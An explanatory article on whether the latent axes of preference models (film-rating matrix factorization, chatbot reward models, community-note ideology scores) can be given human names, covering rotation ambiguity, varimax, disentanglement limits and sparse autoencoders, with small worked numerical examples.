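# Interpreting the Latent Axes of Learned Human Preferences

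## How preferences become positions in a space

Many computer systems predict what a person will like from records of what that person and others liked before. Streaming services use film ratings, the social network X uses votes on Community Notes (corrections that users attach to other people's posts), and chatbot companies use people's judgments of which of two answers is better. In each case, a model learns a list of numbers for every person, every item or both, and these numbers serve as coordinates that give each one a position in a space. Training sets the coordinates to whatever values best predict the recorded choices, without anyone deciding what the coordinates stand for.

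It is not yet known whether the axes of such a space correspond to concerns a person could name, such as humour, political leaning or safety. This matters particularly for chatbots, because developers train them to produce answers that a model of human preferences scores highly. If answers score highly for a bad reason, the chatbot learns a bad habit. Someone who could read the axes might notice the reason before that happens.

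### Ratings and dot products

People's film ratings can be arranged in a table with a row for each person and a column for each film. The table has many gaps because nobody has seen every film. A recommender system, a program that suggests films or products, has to predict the missing ratings. One standard method, matrix factorization, represents each person and each film by a short vector (a list of numbers). Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe each number in a film's vector as the amount of some factor in the film, and the number in the same place in a person's vector as that person's interest in the factor. Either number can be negative. The predicted rating is the dot product of the two vectors, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching places and adding the results.

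Here is an invented table of this kind, with the vectors in brackets. Each prediction starts at 3 stars, and the dot product moves it up or down.

| | Shrek (1, 0) | Goodfellas (−1, 1) | Toy Story (1, 1) | Armageddon (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben (−1, 1) | 2 | 5 | ? | 2 |
| Chloe (1, −1) | 4 | ? | 3 | 4 |

Ana's predicted rating of *Toy Story* is 3 + (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 5, which is what she gave it. The seven vectors reproduce all ten known ratings and also predict the missing ones. Ben should give *Toy Story* 3 + (−1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 3 stars, and Chloe should give *Goodfellas* 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

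Someone who knows the films might name the first axis "suitable for children", because it has two animated family films at one end and a gangster film at the other. The calculation used no such knowledge. Other vectors would also have reproduced the table exactly, because the axes can always be rotated, meaning changed in a way that leaves every prediction the same.

A real system has to find the vectors. Koren and colleagues choose the ones that make this sum as small as possible over all known ratings, with p for a person's vector and q for a film's:

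(rating − p·q)² + λ(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²)

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large values in the vectors, with strength λ, which keeps the vectors from fitting noise in a few ratings. One way to fit the vectors is to fix the films' and solve for the people's, then fix the people's and solve for the films', repeating until the error stops falling.

Koren and colleagues also remove two simple effects before applying the latent factors. Some people are harsh raters, and some films are popular with nearly everyone. In their example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and a critical viewer called Joe gives 0.3 less, so the predicted rating is 3.9 before Joe's particular tastes are considered. The dot product is used to predict only the remainder. The latent factors of such a model therefore mostly describe where people differ, because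 the popularity term already covers what almost everybody likes.

The designer chooses the number of factors. Salako (2026), in *Latent Geometry of Taste*, compared 2, 10, 50 and 100 factors on about 32 million ratings of more than 80,000 films, holding out a fifth of each person's ratings from the fitting to test predictions. Ten factors predicted the held-out ratings best, with a typical error of 0.78 stars. With 100 factors, the error fell as low as 0.42 stars on the training ratings but never below 0.93 on the held-out ones. The model had no genre labels, yet in a plot of the fitted vectors *The Lion King* and *Shrek* lay close together and well away from *Goodfellas*, so distances in the space carry some meaning. To name an axis, however, one would need a coordinate that orders films by a single quality. The plot's two axes were not the model's own, because Salako reduced ten dimensions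 to two to draw it. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, caution that latent factors need not match any property people would describe, and that people usually cannot make sense of them by inspection.

### Comparisons and directions

For chatbots, the items are answers, and there are too many possible answers to give each one a column in a table. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of possible texts as V to the power K, where V is the number of word pieces in the vocabulary and K is the length of the text. People have judged almost none of these, so an answer's vector has to come from its text.

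A language model can supply one. As it processes a prompt x and an answer y, it builds up an internal state, and its state at the last word piece serves as the embedding e(x, y), the list of numbers by which the model represents that answer to that prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, the list has 4,096 entries. A reward model adds one more vector of the same length, the reward head w, and scores the answer with a dot product:

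r = w·e(x, y)

This is the film formula with the answer in place of the film and w in place of the person. But an ordinary reward model uses a single w for everyone whose choices went into the training data.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers use the score. They start with a language model that can follow instructions, train a reward model on people's comparisons, and then adjust the language model so that its answers receive higher scores. The technique became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training a chatbot.

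Comparisons contain no stars, only winners and losers, so the training needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams. It gives the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 as

σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here e is the constant 2.718…, unrelated to the embedding. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large lead gives a probability near 1.

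In a simple example, each embedding has three numbers. Answer 1 is (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), answer 2 is (0.3, 0.6, 0.5), and the reward head is (2, −1, 0.5). Answer 1 scores 1.6 − 0.2 + 0.25 = 1.65, and answer 2 scores 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.25. The gap is 1.4, and σ(1.4) is about 0.80, so the model predicts that about four in five people would choose answer 1.

Adding 10 to both scores would change nothing, since only the gap between them enters the formula. A reward of 1.65 therefore has no meaning in isolation, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy derived from comparisons, not an absolute measure. The rule also assumes that each answer has one underlying quality score. Real choices may not fit this assumption. For example, a group of people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores reproduces that pattern. *What Does Preference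 Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that in such cases training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the actual pattern of choices, by a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. Because training produces scores whether or not people judge on a single scale, the scores are not evidence that they do.

Because both scores use the same w, the gap between them equals w·(e₁ − e₂). In the example, the difference between the embeddings is (0.5, −0.4, 0), and its dot product with w is again 1.4. The third number is zero because the two answers do not differ there. The difference is an arrow from the losing answer to the winning one. If the arrow makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with w, the model predicts the right winner, and otherwise it predicts the wrong one. Doubling the length of w raises the probability in the example from 0.80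 to 0.94 but changes none of the predicted winners, so the model's preferences depend on the direction of w, and its length affects only confidence. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states that a human preference is a direction in the embedding space. Such a direction need not run along a single coordinate, and the w in the example combines all three.

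Bose and colleagues reintroduce individual differences with a model in which everyone shares a handful of reward directions and each person has a short vector of weights on them. The model is a matrix factorization fitted to comparisons. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) further divides each person's weights into a part common to all users, which yields a population direction, and a per-user remainder, which describes how that person departs from it.

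### What there is to interpret

These methods produce three kinds of object, which call for somewhat different questions. Ratings yield a set of unnamed latent factors in no obvious order.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) treats the reward head as the natural axis for any question about a reward model, since every score is a position along it. Luo and colleagues instead find several directions by applying principal component analysis to the arrows from rejected to chosen answers. This method finds the direction in which the arrows vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Each of these directions, called components, can serve as a reward head. The method doesn't determine a component's sign, so someone has to check whether it rewards a quality or punishes it.

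*Steering* means adding a direction to the internal activations of the language model that writes the answers and watching how its output changes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a common way to compute such a direction, which is to run the model on paired texts that do and do not show some behaviour, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The user then multiplies the result by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations while the model writes. Concept directions, which are used to measure a quality in an embedding, come from the same subtraction. In both cases the name is chosen before the direction is computed, so someone has to check that the direction matches the name, and often it matches only partly. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026),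 the effect of steering varies a good deal with the concept, the wording of the prompt and the layer of the network.

### Four tests of a name

A name for an axis can fail in several ways, and evidence against one kind of failure often isn't evidence against another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, recommends judging any such interpretation on five dimensions. Adapted to preferences, these reduce to four tests: stability, prediction, causation and coverage.

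An axis passes the *stability* test if it returns when someone refits the model from a different random start or on a different sample of the data. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For the population direction of Eldagla and colleagues, the cosine was 0.9999 across ten random starts and 0.86 across five different divisions of the data. The second test is stricter, because a fit that repeats on the same comparisons can still depend on which comparisons were used. These results don't carry over to the individual shared directions in their model, because a change of axes can alter those directions without altering any prediction.

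*Prediction* tests the name given to an axis. Someone who knows only that an axis means "humour" should be able to tell where a new film or answer will fall on it. Barez and colleagues measure this as how often people predict a model's behaviour correctly with an explanation, minus how often they do so without it. The items must be new, because people can eventually find a word for any ten films at the end of an axis. A model's own accuracy is no substitute for this test, since Salako's ten factors predict ratings quite well even though none of them has a name.

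The test for *causation* is whether changing the named quality changes the score. Suppose a restaurant guide learns an axis from diners' ratings and someone names it "white tablecloths". The name does well on prediction, since new restaurants with tablecloths score high on the axis. But when a café owner buys tablecloths, the café's ratings don't change, because diners were responding to the cooking, and restaurants with good cooks also tend to buy tablecloths. With chatbots, researchers can test causation by rewriting an answer or by steering the model. Barez and colleagues also ask for specificity, meaning that the change has little effect on anything else. This is hard to achieve in text, because a more polite answer is usually also longer.

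Reading an axis is a poor guide to the outcome of such experiments. Nadaf split each score from two reward models exactly into contributions from the parts of the network. He then swapped each part's activity between the preferred and the rejected answer and measured how much the score changed. Over about 695 pairs per model, the rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. Nadaf suggests that other pathways compensate when one part changes. His experiment tested parts of a network rather than named qualities, but a reading of any axis could similarly fail to predict its effect.

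*Coverage* is how much of the model's predictions the named axes together account for. For embeddings, Barez and colleagues measure what is missing by dividing the squared error of a reconstruction from the known parts by the total variance. A result of 0 means nothing is missing, and 1 means the reconstruction is no better than the average embedding. For preferences, the natural quantity to account for is the gap between two answers' scores. If only the first coordinate in the example of the two answers had a name, it would account for 1.0 of the gap of 1.4. But it would account for none of the gap between two answers that differed only in the second coordinate, however well the name had done on the other three tests.

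## Why the data may not fix the axes

### One set of ratings, several sets of axes

Suppose one person cares only about the action in a film and another only about the romance. If the first axis is action and the second is romance, their vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose also that two films have the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2). Each rating is the dot product of a person's vector and a film's, so the first person rates the films 2 and 1, and the second rates them 1 and 2.

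We can turn all four vectors by 45 degrees without changing any of the ratings. Each vector's first number becomes (action − romance)/√2, and its second becomes (action + romance)/√2. The films move to (0.71, 2.12) and (−0.71, 2.12), and the people to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first person's rating of the first film is (0.71 × 0.71) + (0.71 × 2.12) = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, as before.

But the axes now mean "action minus romance" and "amount of either" instead of "action" and "romance". The person who cared only about action now appears as someone who prefers action to romance and also wants plenty of one or the other. Both descriptions imply the same rating for every possible film, so more ratings would not help anyone choose between them.

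The problem carries over to chatbot answers. In the model of Bose and colleagues, let the K columns of a matrix V be the shared reward directions, and let w be one user's K weights on them. The user's own reward direction is then Vw, which takes the place of the reward head. Take any invertible matrix R, meaning any change of axes that someone could undo, and replace V by VR and w by R⁻¹w. Then

(VR)(R⁻¹w) = V(RR⁻¹)w = Vw

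so every score stays the same, and with it every predicted choice.

A rotation in the strict sense keeps all lengths and angles, but R can also skew the axes. In the film example, suppose the first axis stays "action" and the second becomes "amount of either" (action + romance). The films become (2, 3) and (1, 3). The first person's vector can stay at (1, 0), but the second person's has to become (−1, 1) to give the same ratings. The second person's weight on action has gone from 0 to −1, although the action axis hasn't changed. A weight on one axis therefore depends on what the other axes are.

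The space spanned by the columns of V is meaningful, because mixing the columns never leads outside it. Each user's whole direction Vw is also meaningful, but a single column is not. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only whole directions.

Two fits with identical predictions can thus have first axes 45 degrees apart and score poorly on a stability test. In practice, refitting can change more than the axes. In *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021) trained ten copies of each of three factorization methods on the same data, changing only the random starting values. The vectors differed greatly between copies, and so did the recommendations, which would have stayed the same if only the axes had changed. They measured the overlap between two top-ten lists as the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items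 across both lists. Across the three methods and five datasets, the average overlap ranged from 0.05 to 0.78. The vectors of unpopular items were the least stable, because training rarely updates them and they stay close to their random starting values.

### Stretched axes and cosine similarity

Engineers often avoid the question of axes by comparing items directly, using the cosine of the angle between two films' vectors to measure how similar the films are. Stretching an axis changes this measure, although a strict rotation doesn't. All four versions of the example below give the ratings 2, 1, 1 and 2.

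| Version | People | Films | Cosine between films | Sum of all squared numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 0.8 | 12 |
| Rotated | (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 2.12), (−0.71, 2.12) | 0.8 | 12 |
| Rotated, then films' second number divided by 3 and people's multiplied by 3 | (0.71, 2.12), (−0.71, 2.12) | (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 12 |
| Rotated, with the stretch shared equally | (0.71, 1.22), (−0.71, 1.22) | (0.71, 1.22), (−0.71, 1.22) | 0.5 | 8 |

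Stretching the axes can make two films look quite similar or wholly unrelated without changing the predicted ratings. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that whether this can happen depends on the penalty used in training. Some models permit such stretches because they penalise only the size of the predictions. In one such model, with as many factors as items, a permitted stretch gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of exactly 0. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 people choosing among 1,000 items in five known groups, and found that different permitted stretches produced very different similarities between the items.

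Koren and colleagues penalise the people's and films' vectors separately, which removes this freedom. Among the versions in the table, their penalty would favour the last, which has a sum of 8. This implicitly assumes that people and films should share the scale of each axis equally, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether that gives the most meaningful similarities. Earlier experiments also found that penalising the predictions instead gave better accuracy on held-out data. Neither penalty prevents a strict rotation, because it doesn't change the vectors' lengths.

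Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the training causes the problem, not the cosine. If the training forces every item's vector to have length 1, and the items lie in enough different positions, no uneven stretch can keep all the lengths at 1. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't work, because the stretch has already distorted the angles. This is a good answer to the similarity problem, but it doesn't help name the axes, because vectors of length 1 lie on a sphere, which looks the same whichever way the axes point.

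### Conventions for choosing axes

To get a definite set of axes, an analyst has to add a rule. The most common rule, used in principal component analysis, orders axes by how much of the variation in the data they account for. The singular value decomposition (SVD), a related calculation, follows the same rule. It splits a table into directions for its rows, matching directions for its columns, and a size for each pair. For the four ratings in the example, the sizes are 3 for "amount of either" and 1 for "action minus romance", so the SVD gives the rotated axes. If the analyst first subtracts the average rating of 1.5 from each rating, only "action minus romance" remains.

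This rule assumes that the meaningful qualities lie at right angles to each other and account for different amounts of variation. It leaves the sign of each axis open, and it cannot fix two axes whose sizes are equal. If each person had given a different film 2 and the other film 0, both sizes would be 2, and any two axes at right angles would do equally well. When the sizes are nearly equal, a few new ratings can rotate the axes a lot.

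The amount of variation also depends on what the data include. *Factor Analysis*, an encyclopedia entry from 2004, describes components as statistical artifacts of the variables measured, because a different set of variables yields different components. A streaming service that bought hundreds of war films could get a new first axis without any change in its viewers' tastes. If the table doesn't change, the SVD returns the same axes every time, apart from sign, because it selects them by the same rule. An axis can therefore reappear on refitting even if it matches nothing that viewers care about.

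Another rule forbids negative numbers. It excludes the rotated version of the example but still allows more than one solution. Films at (1, 0) and (0, 1) with people at (2, 1) and (1, 2) also give the right ratings without a negative number. Bose and colleagues require each user's weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1, so that every user is a mixture of the shared directions. This gives each direction a definite sign. But unless some users lie at the extremes, every user could also be written as a mixture of other, more extreme directions. The rule also assumes that nobody gives negative weight to a direction that others weight positively, so the model needs two columns to represent a taste and its opposite.

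An analyst can instead anchor the axes to information from outside the ratings, though the anchor is only as reliable as the judgment behind it. Political scientists use ideal-point models to place legislators on a scale according to their votes, and *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) notes that such models have long needed explicit anchors. Putting one known left-winger on the left, for example, settles the sign. Size penalties can't settle it. In the model behind Community Notes, reversing the sign of every reviewer's and every note's ideology score changes neither the fit nor the penalty. Someone must also decide which reviewers count as neutral before the ratings can separate a note's quality from its ideological appeal.

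### The dispute over rotation in psychology

Psychologists faced this problem decades before recommender systems existed. They gave people many tests, looked for a few factors that could account for the scores, and named the factors after abilities or traits. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, recount that Louis Thurstone proposed rotating the axes until each row of the factor table had as many zeros as possible, which he called simple structure. In 1947 he wrote that the idea had met "a storm of protest from the statisticians". They objected that every rotation fits the data equally well, which Anderson and Rubin proved in 1956 for factors that follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution).

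Thurstone checked whether his axes were more than a matter of taste by plotting each pair of factors against each other and looking for two streaks of points running out from the centre. Such streaks indicate where the axes should go. If the points form an even disc instead, the plot doesn't show where to place the axes, and Thurstone warned that such data seldom yield a clear interpretation.

Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, replaced Thurstone's hand rotations with a calculation. It finds the strict rotation that makes the squared numbers within each column vary as much as possible, so that a few are large and the rest are near zero. For the two films, the squares in the first column are 4 and 1 on the original axes but 0.5 and 0.5 on the rotated ones. Varimax therefore recovers "action" and "romance", whereas the SVD gave "amount of either" and "action minus romance". Both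 methods are standard and fit the four ratings perfectly.

For decades, textbooks repeated the statisticians' objection and also reported that rotated factors were easier to interpret. Rohe and Zeng explain why both could be right. James Clerk Maxwell showed that independent variables look the same after every rotation only if they follow a bell curve. If the hidden factors are independent and extreme values are more common than in a bell curve, varimax recovers the factors from enough data, except for their order and signs. A factor always meets the condition on extreme values if it is zero for more than five-sixths of the items but not all of them. By searching for zeros, Thurstone was therefore indirectly checking whether the data could fix the axes. Rohe and Zeng found the streaks in a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and the words they contained, and varimax lined the streaks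 up with the axes. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) examines how sample size, the number of factors and the frequency of extreme values determine whether varimax works.

The independence of the factors is the more doubtful assumption for preferences. People who love action films may tend to avoid romances, and careful chatbot answers tend to be long. Factor analysis can also fail even when a simple model generated the data. In *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis*, Armstrong (1967) generated data from known factors. The analysis accounted for a large share of the variance but failed to find those factors. According to Preacher and MacCallum, he meant this as a warning to social scientists who hoped to develop theories from data this way.

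A later dispute about personality closely resembles the film example. Hans Eysenck described people by their extraversion and neuroticism. Jeffrey Gray proposed rotating these axes by about 30 degrees, so that the new axes were sensitivity to reward and sensitivity to punishment. *J.A. Gray's Reinforcement Sensitivity Theory (RST) of Personality* (Pickering and Corr, 2008) explains that extraversion then reflects the balance between the two sensitivities, and neuroticism their joint strength. "Action minus romance" and "amount of either" are related to action and romance in much the same way.

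Gray argued for his axes with evidence about causes. In animal experiments, drugs that reduce anxiety changed responses to signals of punishment but had little effect on responses to reward. Conditioning experiments also often found a link with impulsivity, which lies between Eysenck's axes, and not with sociability, which defines extraversion. Such results can favour one set of axes because they show that something affects one quality but not the other, which correlations between questionnaire answers can't show. This evidence didn't settle what to call the axes. Gray called his punishment axis "anxiety", but a revision of the theory in 2000 attributed fear and anxiety to separate brain systems, and Pickering and Corr use "punishment sensitivity" instead.

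### When a network mixes the factors

Varimax can succeed because its model is linear, meaning that the data are weighted sums of the factors. A deep network can combine factors in more complicated ways, and then even non-Gaussian factors may be impossible to recover. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) examines methods meant to produce disentangled descriptions of data such as images, in which each number tracks one underlying factor, such as an object's colour or position.

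Their theorem shows that, for two or more independent factors z, there are infinitely many reversible functions f for which every number in f(z) depends on every factor, while f(z) has exactly the same probability distribution as z. One such function stretches the scale of each factor until its values follow a bell curve, rotates the result, and then undoes the stretching. A process that starts from f(z) can produce the same images, equally often, as one that starts from z. A method that receives only the images cannot tell which process produced them, so the numbers it learns must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets of factors.

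Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven image datasets, six penalty strengths and 50 random starts. They knew the true factors, so they could score how well each model separated them. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in these scores, method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest. Because of the random start, a model with a bad setting often scored higher than one with a good setting. No measure reliably identified the good models without using the true factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the scores do not always reflect the same definition of disentanglement.

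The theorem rules out recovery without assumptions about both the model and the data. Locatello and colleagues suggest extra information that might help, including labels for some of the factors, knowledge of which examples share a factor, the order of events in time, and the results of acting on the objects. With preferences, a researcher could ask people for their reasons or show them answers that differ in one known respect.

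### Qualities that rarely come apart

An ordinary reward model has a single reward head, so there is no R to choose, but its training comparisons can still fail to fix the head's direction. In the earlier example, both answers' embeddings had 0.5 as their third number, so a comparison between them would fit equally well with any third weight in the reward head. If no pair in the data differed in that number, only a penalty or the starting values would determine the weight.

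The same holds for two qualities that always rise and fall together, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They tested a milder case on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot answers scored separately for truthfulness and instruction-following. They invented a user whose reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and trained reward models on that user's choices without giving the models the scores. When the two qualities were uncorrelated in training, the model correctly predicted 69.3% of new choices on similar data and 64.5% on data where the qualities tended to move in opposite directions. With a training correlation of 0.9, the figures were 67.6% and 57.8%.

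Accuracy on similar data fell by less than two points, which would hardly have alerted anyone to the problem. The correlation is 0.63 in the whole dataset, so the problem also arises outside artificial cases. Because the qualities did not always occur together, enough data would in principle have separated their effects. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting comparisons that deliberately vary one quality, instead of relying on whatever users happen to ask and receive.

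### Interpreting a space without its columns

A learned space can still be interpreted even if the data do not fix its axes. In Cato Unbound (2007), the psychologist Eric Turkheimer compared the axes of human ability to latitude and longitude. People invented these lines, and a grid running from northwest to southeast would locate every place equally well. Changing the grid does not move the towns, and we can still find out which ones are on the coast.

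For films, the corresponding question is whether some combination of the coordinates tracks a named quality. Suppose viewers label the two films in the example with 2 and 1 units of action. Neither coordinate on the rotated axes matches these labels, but adding 0.71 times the first to 0.71 times the second gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 for one film and −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 for the other. An ordinary regression would fit the labels equally well after any invertible change of axes, because its weights would change to compensate. So although the ratings can't determine whether the first axis is action, whether someone can read action off the space doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

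Determining whether viewers were responding to that quality requires the causation test. Romance and "action minus romance" can be read from the same space just as accurately, so choosing among them requires the kind of evidence Gray looked for.

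## What the factors of recommender systems turned out to mean

### Reading film axes by eye

The Netflix Prize, a contest that ended in 2009, offered a million dollars for more accurate predictions of people's film ratings. The winning entry relied on latent factors. Koren and colleagues factorized Netflix's ratings and interpreted the first two factors by plotting a selection of films along them. The first axis had lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience at one end, and dramas and comedies with serious undertones and strong female leads at the other. The second axis ran from quirky independent films that critics admired to formulaic mainstream ones.

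Each of these descriptions combines several qualities. The first axis could track how serious a film is, how old its audience is or how many women watch it, and the position of a solemn war film with an all-male cast would depend on which. The second could track originality or how many people had heard of the film. A plot like this can show that films a knowledgeable person would group together do lie together, but not which name is right or whether any of them holds for films left off the plot.

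Another team, Takács and colleagues, labelled individual axes from the same ratings. Their labels included "Legendary", "Typical for men", "Romantic" and "NOT Monty Python". In *Extracting Features from Ratings*, Selke and Balke (2011) describe both attempts and suspect hindsight bias in the labels. They recommend collecting descriptions of the films before anyone looks at the factors, then using an algorithm to compare the two.

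### Predicting genres from factors, and factors from genres

Selke and Balke fitted vectors to about 10 million ratings of 8,938 films from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They described the films by their genres in the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), whose staff and users assign genres under published guidelines. They trained classifiers on 40% of the films to recognise each of 13 genres from a film's vector, then tested the classifiers on other films.

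Raw accuracy would be misleading here because only 5% of the films were war films, so a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 95% of the time. Selke and Balke therefore measured the share of this naive method's errors that a classifier removed. With 100 factors, their best classifier removed 56% of the errors for horror, 47% for drama and 45% for comedy, but only 11% for romance, 8% for crime and 5% for war. The average was 25%. A simpler classifier, which looked for a single direction that separated each genre from the rest, averaged 20%.

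So the space did contain information about genre, though less than the earlier readings had suggested. Many researchers consider factors restricted to non-negative numbers easier to interpret, but these did worse, and the best classifier averaged 14% on them. The classifiers could also combine all 100 coordinates, so they could identify horror films without any single axis corresponding to "horror".

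Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering*, worked in the opposite direction and predicted each factor from facts about the film. They took genres, directors and keywords from IMDb, and storytelling conventions from the website TV Tropes. They then put the predicted factors into the recommender in place of the real ones. If a is the list of facts about a film, f_j(a) the resulting prediction of its factor j, and u_j a person's interest in that factor, the predicted rating becomes

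u₁f₁(a) + u₂f₂(a) + … + u_k f_k(a)

The result is a "shadow model" that uses only named facts. Decision trees, which sort films through a series of questions, reproduced the original predictions better than weighted sums of the facts did. The best version used 50 factors and trees up to five questions deep. Among the other versions, the one that best matched the factors was not the one that best matched the ratings, so a model can give similar recommendations for somewhat different reasons.

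To explain a recommendation, Datta and colleagues replaced one fact about the film with a randomly drawn value, kept the others fixed and measured the average change in the predicted rating. For example, they might attribute a high predicted rating for *Star Trek* to its genre and to keywords about action in space.

### Building factors from rules

A designer can also make the factors depend on rules from the start, instead of naming them afterwards. *The FacT* (Tao, Jia and colleagues, 2019) bases these rules on the topics that people mention in their reviews. The program might first divide restaurant customers into those who often mention burgers, those who mention them less often and those who never do. Everyone in a group shares a vector, and the program chooses the topic and threshold that give the best recommendations. It then divides each group again by another topic, forming a tree,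 and corrects the vectors. A second tree sorts the restaurants by the number of favourable mentions of each topic minus the number of unfavourable ones.

The rules did not make the recommendations less accurate. Tao and colleagues measured ranking quality with a standard score that equals 1 when the right items are at the top of the list. On Amazon reviews of phones and accessories, their model scored 0.148 for the top ten items, while the best of seven alternatives scored 0.135. On Yelp restaurant reviews, the scores were 0.150 and 0.138.

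They also collected 300 questionnaires comparing their model with two others that give explanations. Each participant read a stranger's reviews and answered on that person's behalf, on a scale from 1 to 5. For the Amazon data, when asked whether they had any idea how each model made its recommendations, participants gave the new model 3.88 and the others 3.07 and 3.02. When asked whether the explanations matched the person's preferences, they gave the new model 4.03 and the better of the other two 3.88, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The rules clearly helped people feel they understood the system, but the evidence that the rules described anyone's tastes better was much weaker.

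The names in this model describe the path that assigns a person a vector, but the vector's 20 coordinates remain unnamed. The customer tree also counts praise and complaints together, so "often mentions cleanliness" could describe someone who values a clean restaurant or someone who happened to visit dirty ones. At the end of each path, the model adds a separate correction for every customer and item, which the rules do not explain.

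### Sparse autoencoders on recommender embeddings

More recent work tries to name the features inside recommenders that nobody designed to be interpretable. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding as a few active features from a larger dictionary. Like varimax, it favours some sets of axes over others, because it is trained to produce descriptions in which most numbers are zero. *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied this to recommenders trained only on records of who chose what, and used the items' titles and categories to name the features. Papers on recommenders usually call these features neurons.

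An autoencoder normally learns to reproduce an embedding as closely as possible. In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025) argue that this is not enough for a recommender, which uses each embedding only in combination with another. Suppose a film's vector is (1, 1), and one autoencoder reproduces it as (0.8, 1) and another as (1, 0.8). Both have a squared error of 0.04. But for a viewer with the vector (3, 0.5), the original dot product is 3.5 and the two copies give 2.9 and 3.4, so the first copy changes the film's score for this viewer much more.

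Arviv and colleagues therefore train the autoencoder on both kinds of error:

α × (squared error of the embedding) + β × (squared error of the predicted scores)

They calculate the second part by passing the reconstructed person and item through the original recommender, which stays fixed, and comparing the result with its original score. Stretching the axes would change the embedding error but not the score error, so the second part depends only on what the data can determine. Further penalties keep most features inactive. When β was 0, the reconstructed recommender's top 30 items agreed poorly with the original top 30. Raising β improved the agreement, but at high values more features became active at once and each feature's items had less in common.

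Arviv and colleagues tested the method on film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from the music service Last.FM. For each dataset, they trained a matrix factorization and a second recommender that replaces the dot product with a small neural network. They gave GPT-4.5, a language model, the items for which a feature was most active, and it named the feature if it found a common theme. They then counted how many of the 50 most active items had the matching label. The table gives some of the results for films.

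| Name of feature | Matrix factorization | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horror | 100% | 96% |
| Children's | 88% | 98% |
| Comedy | 100% | 66% |
| Drama | 98% | 65% |
| Action | 60% | no such feature |
| Crime | 52% | 48% |
| 1990s action | 94% | 98% |

These percentages should be compared with how common each genre is. In Selke and Balke's larger collection, 55% of films were dramas and 10% were horror films. If the proportions here are similar, 50 films drawn at random would score about 55% for drama and 10% for horror, so the neural network's 96% for horror is impressive but its 65% for drama is not. The scoring is also partly circular, because the films used to name a feature are among those counted in its favour. This is the same hindsight problem as before, except that GPT-4.5 chooses the name instead of a person looking at a plot. The prediction test requires films that were not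 used to choose the name.

Matches also tend to weaken further down the list. For matrix factorization on Last.FM, all ten of the most active artists for the "reggae" feature had that label, but only 60% of the top 50 did. Even a feature that scores 100% on its top 50 films could be inactive for every other film in the genre.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025) addressed this last problem by also measuring how often a feature was active when the genre was present. Its recommenders learn only from people's viewing histories and predict the next film in each. For each of 19 MovieLens genres, the researchers chose the feature that correlated best with it from a dictionary of 2,048. The best match was for horror, with a feature that had a correlation of 0.71 and was active for 89% of horror films. The worst was for crime, with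 a correlation of 0.29 and a feature active for 34% of crime films. The average correlation was 0.44. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common, so the horror label accounts for about half of the variation in its feature, and the crime label for about 8%.

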